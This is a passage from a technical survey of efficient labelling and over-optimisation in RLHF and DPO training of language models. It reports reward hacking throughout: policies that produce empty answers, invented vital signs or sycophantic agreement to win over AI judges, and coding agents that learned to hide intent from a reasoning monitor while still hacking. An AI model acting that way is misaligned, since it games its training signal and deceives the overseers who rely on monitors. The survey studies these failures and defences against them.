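*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives another example of why single predictions are not enough. In a row of slot machines, all but one pay out at random half the time. The remaining machine either always pays or never does, with equal odds. Every machine has a 50 per cent chance of paying on the next try, so only a joint prediction about two tries can identify the odd machine, which must give the same result twice. It is also the only machine worth testing. Ensembles can make such joint predictions.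 The paper also found that a small add-on network, the epinet, matched large ensembles with far less computation.

### Double Thompson sampling

Picking the most uncertain pair can waste labels on bad answers, because the heads may disagree about which of two poor answers is worse. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling adapts this to comparisons. It picks a head at random and takes the answer that head scores highest, then keeps drawing heads at random until one scores a different answer highest, which becomes the second answer. An answer that no head ranks first therefore has almost no chance of being selected.

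Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this with ten heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Nano generated 100 answers to each prompt, and each method chose two for a simulated judge to compare. The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. Nano's weights never changed. To measure progress, the researchers compared the learned reward model's top pick from 100 answers with an ordinary answer from Nano.

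Double Thompson sampling achieved the highest win rate. It matched the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. It also beat the best method that used a single reward model with no measure of uncertainty. Choosing the most uncertain pair, known as infomax, worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that infomax kept gathering information that did not help identify good answers.

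All the methods eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, since they trained only its small heads and kept the language model beneath them fixed.

### From offline labels to chosen pairs

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label while also training the policy. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned to imitate good answers. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and collected one label per prompt. The labels came from a simulated judge, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They compared four methods.

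| Method | Source of the labelled answers | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random | Reward model first, then policy, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, refreshed every 25,600 labels | Random | Both restart from their initial weights each round |
| Online | The current policy | Random, from sixteen answers | Both change after every 64 labels |
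| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy | The most uncertain pair among sixteen answers | As for online, plus the ensemble |

All four methods trained the policy on its own fresh answers, scored by the learned reward model, as in standard RLHF. "Offline" here therefore means that the labels are on old answers, so the comparison tests the value of labelling fresh answers, not just of training on them.

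The uncertainty-guided method used 100 heads. Each combined a trainable network with a fixed random one, which helps make the heads' predictions differ where there are no data. Together, the heads added less than 5 per cent to the parameter count. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the method sent the judge the pair with the highest variance in predicted outcome.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. According to the initial reward model, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

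The uncertainty-guided policy, trained with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched the win rate of the offline policy, trained with 200,000. Win rates were measured against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts.

This figure combines the gain from going online with the gain from choosing pairs. Asghari and colleagues conclude that both gains are large but do not give a separate saving for either. The online and uncertainty-guided runs shared nearly all their training steps, so the difference between them mostly reflects the choice of pair. The gain from going online is harder to interpret, because the online method also used a modified policy update and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept their language model fixed, so their results are further evidence that choosing pairs can save many labels on its own.

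The most-uncertain rule fell behind in the earlier study, so it is perhaps surprising that it worked so well here. This may be because the policy was improving, which made poor answers rarer among its samples, so fewer labels went to comparing bad answers with each other.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would be worth a billion offline labels, a saving of 1,000 times. To get this figure, they fitted each method's win rate with the formula

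w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b differ between methods. Two methods have equal win rates when their values of (n/a)^b are equal. The number of offline labels needed to match n chosen ones therefore grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b.

The number of chosen labels rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the number of offline labels rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. This implies a ratio of about 2.2 between the logarithms of the two increases. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million chosen labels would match about 230 million offline ones. If it were 1, they would match 10 million, still ten times as many.

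The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100 per cent, although offline training often plateaus or declines. The experiment measured the tenfold saving, but the thousandfold saving is a guess about a range that nobody has tested.

### The collapse of online runs, and the nudge

With earlier online algorithms, the win rate rose at first and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the collapse, but both gave a lower win rate than the final method.

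The policy update raises or lowers an answer's log probability with a weight of p − ½, where p is the reward model's predicted chance that the answer beats the other one in its pair. Each pair appears in both orders, so if p is 0.8 for the better answer, that answer gets a weight of +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. Adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every weight prevented the collapse. With a nudge of 0.02, the weights become +0.32 and −0.28, and two equally good answers each get +0.02 instead of zero.

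Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not show why. In theory, a constant push has no effect on average when the answers come from the policy's full distribution, because it pushes up every answer in proportion to how often it occurs. But they sampled each token from only the five most likely candidates. A constant push on such answers moves probability towards likely tokens and away from those never sampled in training. It may therefore counteract a loss of probability to unseen text, as the extra term in *GroupDPO* seems to do.

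The method's KL penalty is unlikely to provide the same protection, because it pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent weights rather than the starting model.

Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online method. A reward model allows more policy training per label. In the online method, each batch of 64 labels supported policy training on 256 pairs, half of them from prompts with no labels.

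### What a simulated judge can hide

In these experiments, the same simulated judge supplied the labels and scored the results. It acts as the gold reward, and the learned reward model is the proxy. The win rates can therefore show when a policy exploits the reward model's errors, but not when it exploits the judge's. Asghari and colleagues did not measure over-optimisation against real people's preferences.

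Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained Gemma-2B with online DPO on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model designed for safety. By step 500, all 16 answers they checked were empty, yet the policy's win rate as scored by Beaver-7B was still above 70 per cent. More efficient exploration does not remove this risk, because a method that learns a judge's preferences from a tenth of the labels may learn the judge's mistakes just as quickly.

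The tenfold saving could be smaller with human raters. The simulated judge draws its labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which is exactly what the reward model assumes, whereas human preferences may not fit any set of rewards. Other groups would also find the saving hard to check, because the paper deliberately leaves out some of the detail needed to reproduce the results.

### Active selection for DPO

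Methods that choose pairs for DPO often rely on the implicit reward, but they disagree about which pairs to choose.

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) chose to label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They hoped to find pairs that the model ranked confidently but wrongly, since DPO gives those the most weight. They tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 256 labels on film reviews, the win rate was 82 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for random pairs. With 512 labels on Reddit summaries, it was 60 per cent, compared with 56 per cent.

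The rule becomes less useful as the model's confidence becomes better justified. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that it did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that later in training it mostly picks pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Their own method favours pairs whose effect on the model's weights would differ most from that of earlier pairs. It gave higher average rewards than random selection on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, although in one setting the methods ended with similar rewards. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the answers.

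Other researchers favour pairs with a small gap. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative because they are the most ambiguous. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) requested labels only for pairs with a small implicit-reward gap and let the model label the others. They used a fixed dataset and a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared average scores on six benchmarks.

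| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active selection with the model's own labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active selection without them | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Ordinary DPO had almost reached its plateau by 35,700 labels, so halving the number of labels is less impressive than it sounds. Without the model's own labels, active selection did slightly worse than DPO. Most of the method's advantage came from one test, TruthfulQA, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge were lower than DPO's.

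Oh and colleagues tested a version of the large-gap rule in online DPO on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. With GPT-5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7 per cent of comparisons with its starting model after training on random pairs and 49.0 per cent after active selection. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time might be acceptable if people supplied the labels, but it is hard to justify with a fast automatic judge.

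Active selection prevented some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with either of two reward models, it lost 10 to 12 points of benchmark accuracy on average under random selection, because some runs failed badly, but almost none under active selection. On general instructions, some runs collapsed even with active selection. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their results do not show whether an ensemble would do better.

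In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) did use an ensemble. For each prompt, 30 different models wrote the candidate answers, and a selection rule chose two for an AI judge to label. The researchers then used the resulting datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| How the pair was chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
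|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best answer by one head, worst by another | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling often paired two strong answers, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. The two rules that selected pairs with a large gap in quality did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. However, more than half of their advantage came from AlpacaEval 2. The candidate answers also came from models of very different ability, so large gaps were easier to find than they would be among one policy's own answers.

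These results may help explain why Asghari and colleagues did better with a reward model. In DPO, the same pair has to provide information about preferences and move the policy in a useful direction, and the most informative pair may contain no good answer. With a reward model, different pairs can serve these two purposes. In the Gemma experiments, the uncertain pairs trained the reward model, while three-quarters of the pairs that trained the policy matched a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

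## Whether new labels each round cure over-optimisation

In most of the online experiments so far, a fixed reward model or AI judge labelled the policy's new answers, so its mistakes persisted throughout training. Developers can instead have people label the latest answers each round and retrain the reward model on those labels, so that it can learn about the kind of answer the policy now writes.

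### Why the same search can help or harm

Suppose a policy invents a citation in one answer out of 1,000, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. With 16 samples per prompt, 1.6 per cent of prompts produce at least one such answer. An exploration bonus that makes these answers ten times as common raises that share to 15 per cent. If the reward model chooses the preferred answer in each pair, answers with invented citations win their comparisons, and training makes them more common. If people who check citations choose instead, those answers lose, and the reward model learns to score them lower.

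Exploration against a fixed judge can still help because it also finds good answers that the judge scores correctly. However, the loop cannot distinguish these from answers that the judge overrates.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* states this limit in a theorem about methods that train the policy to match differences in reward scores. The theorem's bound on the policy's error includes the reward model's own error, which more samples or rounds cannot reduce.

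### Several rounds with the same judge

Answers often grow longer when the same model keeps labelling them. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds. New rounds kept raising the win rate, while more epochs on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain. But without a length penalty, the answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round, and the length-controlled win rate was far below the raw one. A length penalty prevented most of this growth. *AIPO* (2024) also reports that length exploitation severely hurt performance when models trained repeatedly on their own answers.

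Quality can also decline. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, both when a model judged its own answers and when its implicit reward ranked them. The paper suggests that using different prompts in each round might help. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) divided its prompts between three rounds, and DPO levelled off instead of declining. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first row comes from a different experiment, so its scores cannot be compared with those in the other rows.

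| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, judging its own answers | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| XPO, with its exploration bonus | 41.0 | 41.3 | 42.4 |
| POWER-DL, designed to resist reward errors | 41.4 | 43.5 | 46.6 |

XPO plateaued despite its bonus. POWER-DL was still improving in the third round, so the other methods had not achieved all the improvement possible in three rounds.

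Some experiments found no decline. On-policy DPO was still improving after three rounds in *Coverage Improvement*, where a fixed reward model labelled every pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also trained repeatedly against one reward model and found no consistent sign of reward hacking. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and truthfulness did not fall systematically. These benchmarks would probably miss flattery or padding, so the results are only weak evidence that the policy had not exploited the reward model.

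The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how strongly training has optimised against the judge. Three rounds with a strong penalty for moving away from the initial model may end well before the gold reward peaks, while one long round with a weak penalty may continue past the peak.

### More data for a fixed reward model

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested whether RLHF improves with computing power as pretraining does. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models of 9 to 200 billion parameters. The reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained on its own fresh answers.

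Most of the benefit from sampling more answers per prompt came from going from one to four. With 16, the score on AlignBench, a test of general chat, fell significantly. After early training, extra prompts brought only marginal gains, even though the reward kept rising. With four samples per prompt and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised a 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. Larger policies gained less from a reward model of a given size.

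The reward model's errors may not explain all of this. When Hou and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, quality rose much more than when they trained the policy. The reward model could therefore rank better answers higher, but the policy did not learn to give those answers reliably.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance trained policies of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million prompts to the original one million did not improve the results, and test scores peaked at about step 3,500 before gradually falling.

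To find out why, they examined the rewards on the new prompts. Their reward model scored an answer above 0.5 if it rated the answer better than a reference. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90 per cent of the prompts. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references, and that reward hacking became more frequent and severe as the score rose.

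They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, and began training on programming and mathematics before mixing in other tasks. This beat training on the original million prompts by 1.1 points on one of their test sets. Automatic checks, such as running the code, resisted reward hacking best, followed by a reward model that could see the correct answer, and then one that could see only a good sample answer.

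The choice of prompts and the reliability of the reward mattered more than the amount of data, which revises the earlier picture of diminishing returns. Labels on fresh answers can also change the returns. In Asghari and colleagues' Gemma experiments, such labels contributed to a tenfold saving. But Shen and colleagues warn that the policy's answers become less varied as training continues, which limits further gains even if retraining the reward model reduces hacking.

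### Four rounds with new labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured what happens when every round uses new labels. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard.

In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

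In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found, and it collapsed to below zero beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated labels to train the reward model. Using all of them worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 pairs, or a sample of 1,000 pairs from all rounds, was less effective but still far better than the first round.

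The results with only the latest pairs are the clearest evidence for fresh labels, because the fourth reward model was trained on no more comparisons than the first. The extra benefit of pooling could come from having more data, since the pooled set had grown to 4,000 pairs. Wolf and colleagues do not report a run with 4,000 labels on the initial policy's answers, which would have separated the effect of fresh labels from that of more data.

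They also tried averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far. With 70 million parameters per model, this was little better than using only the latest one. By the fourth round, however, ensembles of past reward models with 160 million parameters nearly matched the results of pooling the data.

The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every setting. The average scores also understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two diverged again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first.

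Retraining may never settle completely, because each new reward model leads to a new policy, whose answers the next reward model must judge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which this process converges quickly to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, especially with a weak penalty, which magnifies the effect of small changes in reward.

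### Whether to restart the policy

Restarting from the initial policy each round was the safest choice, and Bai and colleagues had done the same in 2022. Restarting discards the bad behaviour the policy has learned but keeps the labels that exposed it. However, the policy must also relearn useful behaviour each round, which limits how far it can improve.

When the researchers instead continued training from the latest policy, the drift accumulated. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted kept improving, with labels sampled the same way.

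Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's falling entropy. New labels can lower the reward model's score for a bad behaviour, but a low-entropy policy rarely samples anything better for training to reinforce.

One compromise started each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Its performance improved steadily and benefited from the larger reward model, but it never fully matched restarting and could not recover the most over-optimised runs. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy therefore has a strong reason to stop each round early.

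The models were small, and the gold model applied the same standard in every round. Human raters disagree and overlook errors, so new human labels may correct a reward model less reliably.

### Reusing the old labels

Developers who cannot afford new labels can try reweighting the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann and Ishida, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. The method requires no new labels or samples. In experiments on summarisation and chat, it performed significantly better than standard RLHF.

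The correction works only while the old answers still resemble the new ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons receive a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 0.1. The dataset is then equivalent to about 12 equally weighted comparisons, by a standard formula for effective sample size. If the policy starts to write something that appears nowhere in the old data, reweighting that data can't show whether it is good.

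### Which answers to label before training

Collecting new labels over many rounds is expensive because each round also requires another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask how to use a small number of expert labels before the main optimisation begins. In their protocol, experts label a few answers, and developers use the labels to correct an AI judge, then train the policy against the corrected judge.

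As their earlier example showed, typical answers from the starting model rarely reveal errors on rare ones. In a simplified model, K kinds of bad answer together make up a fraction ε of the starting model's output. Finding them all by labelling its typical answers takes on the order of (K log K)/ε labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which needs only on the order of K log K labels, and they prove that this is the best possible rate. If ε is 3 per cent, envelope sampling needs about 33 times fewer labels.

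Their method follows from a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ C · V / (2β).

They write β for the inverse of the penalty strength, so their formulas look different. V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the answers chosen for labelling. C is the coverage coefficient of the labelled answers, taken over every policy that training might produce. Labels are most useful if they cover every answer that training could plausibly make common.

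Suppose training could lead to any of three policies, depending on the correction. There are three possible answers, and each policy gives a different one 90 per cent of the time and the other two 5 per cent of the time each. If experts label samples from the first policy, C is 0.9/0.05, or 18. The envelope takes the highest probability that each answer has under any of the policies, here 0.9 for all three, and scales these numbers to add up to one. Each answer then makes up a third of the labelled sample, and C falls to 0.9/(1/3), or 2.7, the lowest value possible.

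In practice, developers do not know which policies are possible, so they assume that the judge's errors stay within certain limits. They first train a policy against the uncorrected judge. In the simplest case, an answer with probability p under that policy enters the envelope in proportion to

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−S/β)),

where S is the largest assumed difference between the judge's errors on any two answers. If the policy gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 39 and 1 per cent and S/β is 3, the envelope selects them 47, 45 and 8 per cent of the time. The rare answer is now eight times as likely to reach an expert.

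This is also deliberate exploration, but an expert judges the unusual answers before any of them can influence the final policy.

### What the labels prevented

Dandapanthula and colleagues first tested envelope sampling on medical notes. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter model judged their completeness. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the policy had invented them. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, supplied the reference judgements in place of physicians. Another model then used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's scoring rules.

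Before training, 1.6 per cent of the policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After 128 DPO updates, the share was 19.8 per cent when the labelled notes came from the starting model and 1.0 per cent when they came from the envelope. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training. It fell to 0.563 after training on notes from the starting model and was 0.658 after training on notes from the envelope. Envelope sampling therefore prevented a decline but barely improved on the policy before training.

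The rewritten rules help explain the difference. They gave the lowest score to any invented measurement when the labels came from the envelope, but only capped or reduced the score when the labels came from the starting model.

The second test used trivia questions in which the user said they believed a wrong answer, and a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The policy, based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. Its error rate was 3.1 per cent at first, and rose to 37.7 per cent when it was optimised against the uncorrected judge with β = 0.25.

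After 256 labels on the starting model's answers, the error rate was still 33.5 per cent, but it fell to 2.1 per cent when the same number of labels were used on answers from the envelope. The researchers calculated the optimised policies exactly instead of training them, so the result isolates the effect of choosing which answers to label but leaves out the difficulties of real training.

### Comparison with ordinary iterated RLHF

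A simpler alternative is to label samples from the policy trained against the uncorrected judge, which amounts to one round of ordinary iterated RLHF. The table compares this with the other two sources of answers. The medical results come from a shorter run of 64 updates, with 192 notes for each source. The last column comes from a simulation in which the judge overrated four rare answers by different amounts.

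| Source of the labelled answers | Wrong trivia answers | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality of notes | Simulated shortfall after 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.5% | 29 | 0.589 | About 4.0 |
| Policy trained against the judge | 4.8% | 1 | 0.680 | Above 3.4 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 4 | 0.666 | Below 0.2 |

On medical notes, the simpler method did at least as well as the envelope, and its notes contained significantly fewer unsupported claims. The two methods had selected 17 of the same 24 notes for labelling. Most of the benefit there came from letting the policy exploit the judge first and then labelling the resulting notes.

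The envelope had a large advantage only in the simulation. In that simulation, the policy concentrated on the most overrated answer, so labels on its samples corrected that error and missed the other three. Repeated rounds might reveal the rest one at a time, but the researchers tested only one round.

Sampling from the envelope can also take a lot of computation. The simplest method draws answers from the judge-trained policy and rejects most of the common ones. In one simulation, it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each answer it kept. Training a policy to sample directly from the envelope avoids these rejections, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown this working only on small problems where they could list every answer. Their guarantee also depends on the assumed limits on the judge's errors, which developers usually cannot check.

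### Errors that the labeller misses

New labels can correct only the errors the labeller notices. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators adapt to each other, so repairing an evaluator may redirect or hide the exploitation instead of ending it. They cite experiments by Baker and colleagues with coding agents, in which a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught reward hacking more effectively than one that saw only their actions. But when the monitor's judgements became part of the training signal, agents could learn to keep their intent out of their reasoning while continuing to hack.

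More rounds would not solve this problem if the labeller saw the same limited evidence each time. For example, a physician who reads only a medical note may be unable to tell an invented blood pressure reading from a real one. The physician can check whether anyone mentioned the reading if the transcript is also provided.

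## Training cautiously where the reward is uncertain

A developer who cannot collect new labels can instead discount high scores that rest on little evidence when training the policy. This approach, called pessimism, scores an uncertain answer below its estimated reward, whereas an exploration bonus scores it above.

### The lowest score in an ensemble

Suppose three reward models, trained on the same comparisons from different random starts, score two answers. One answer resembles many in the training data and the other resembles none.

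| | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.2, 1.3, 2.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The unfamiliar answer has the higher average score, but the other answer ranks higher if we compare their lowest scores, or if we subtract more than 0.375 times the variance from each average.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They point out that averaging is not cautious, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still raise the average. Using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. In tests with a gold reward model, like those of Gao and colleagues, ensembles reduced reward hacking.

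Suppose, however, that all three models have learned to give long answers higher scores, and that the unfamiliar answer is long enough to gain 2 points from each. Its scores become 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4. These are no further apart than before, and even the lowest is twice the familiar answer's highest score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found such shared errors in practice. Ensembles outperformed single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because every model made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when each reward model was built from a separately pretrained language model than when the models differed only in their fine-tuning seed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the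 policy converges to the one that is optimal for the models' average reward, including any bias they share.

Ensembles also need more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes AdvPO, which uses less of both by estimating uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model.

### Why DPO's penalty barely restrains rare answers

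DPO's only built-in safeguard is its KL penalty. In the earlier coverage example, raising an answer's probability 500-fold, from 0.001 to 0.5, added only about 2.8 units of KL divergence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty should grow with the ratio itself, meaning the new policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference's. The ratio is 500 for the rare answer in this example, so if the reward model is wrong about that answer, the error counts 500 times as much under the new policy as under the reference. Apart from constants, the chi-squared divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's answers, which is about 250 here.

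Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. If z is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO's is

β(z + log z).

In χPO, β sets the strength of both a chi-squared penalty and a KL penalty. The logarithm from the KL penalty remains because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula linking policy and reward no longer holds. χPO also caps the reward gap between the two answers.

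Suppose one answer's probability has not changed and the model has to represent another answer's reward as 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, DPO must make the better answer 148 times as likely as before, while χPO must make it only 4.5 times as likely. With the same β and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 22,000 under DPO and roughly 11 under χPO.

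An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of a wrong reward. The reference model gives a decent answer (true reward 0.5) 50 per cent of the time and a poor one (0) 49 per cent of the time. It also gives an excellent answer (1) and a useless one (0), each 0.5 per cent of the time. The comparisons include neither of these rare answers, and the learned reward ranks the useless one above the excellent one.

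| | Decent answer | Useless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

A stronger penalty helps DPO, but no value of β takes it above 0.42. DPO favours the overrated answer when the penalty is weak, while a strong penalty leaves too much probability on the poor answer.

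Huang and colleagues prove that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas DPO needs data that cover the answers of every possible policy. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a model that can represent the best policy, and comparisons between answers sampled from the reference policy. The last assumption often fails because many developers train on public datasets of other models' answers.

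### Keeping the preferred answers likely

A simpler safeguard adds a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO loss:

−log σ(βh) − η log π(y⁺),

where η sets the strength of the new term. As an earlier section explained, DPO alone cannot distinguish a policy that gives two compared answers half the time each from one that gives them almost never. The SFT term can. Its value, before multiplying by η, is 0.69 when the preferred answer has probability 0.5 and 6.9 when it has probability 0.001.

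Several groups derived this SFT term from pessimism, which means training the policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. Huang and colleagues object that the guarantee requires a convex set of candidate policies, which language models do not provide. In their example, the only candidates are the correct reward function and the one with the rare answers swapped. Both lead to the same probabilities for the familiar answers, so the SFT term has the same value for both. If the average of the two reward functions were also a candidate, the SFT term would favour it, because neither rare answer would then take much probability from the decent one.

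*Sail into the Headwind*, which introduced POWER-DL, distinguishes two ways in which a few unlucky labels can mislead training. The policy may adopt a poor answer that has few comparisons and wins by chance, or abandon a good answer that the starting model already favours but that loses by chance. The paper proves that DPO can make the first error even when the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best one is bounded. In the proof's example, DPO loses more than 0.15 of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10 per cent. More comparisons do not help if the poor answer still has only one label.

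The first part of the method, POWER, addresses poor answers that look good by chance. It drops the reference policy from the loss, compares average log probabilities per token, and adds a length-averaged SFT term. The second part, dynamic labels (DL), protects good answers that look poor by chance. After each update, the label on a pair moves a little towards the model's current preference. If a pair is rarely compared, the label reaches that preference before the model has changed much, and the pair stops affecting training, whereas the model learns the preference in the data first if the pair is compared often. Most pairs in a language dataset occur only once, so the distinction presumably depends on whether similar pairs push the model the same way.

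The experiments used two sets of prompts, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. For each set, a lightly trained Llama-3-8B learned from other models' answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned from its own. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | HelpSteer2, others' answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, others' answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
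| None | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with SFT term | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

χPO roughly matched or beat DPO when the model had written the answers itself, and did much worse when other models had written them. This fits the assumption in its proof, although the starting models differed too. The SFT term helped in only one of the four settings. It may be more useful as protection against collapse, as in the *GroupDPO* experiments on mathematics, than as a way to raise chat scores.

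POWER-DL scored highest in every setting, but caution does not explain all of its lead over DPO. SimPO, which averages over length like POWER but has no pessimistic term, came within a point of POWER in two settings and beat it in one of them. The evidence for the dynamic labels is clearer, because adding them to POWER raised its score by 2 to 3.6 points in every setting.

### An ensemble of policies

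The guarantees for χPO and for the SFT term require some knowledge of the distribution that produced the answers. Nobody outside the companies concerned can compute that distribution for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, which includes answers by GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed their method, PEPO, to work without this knowledge.

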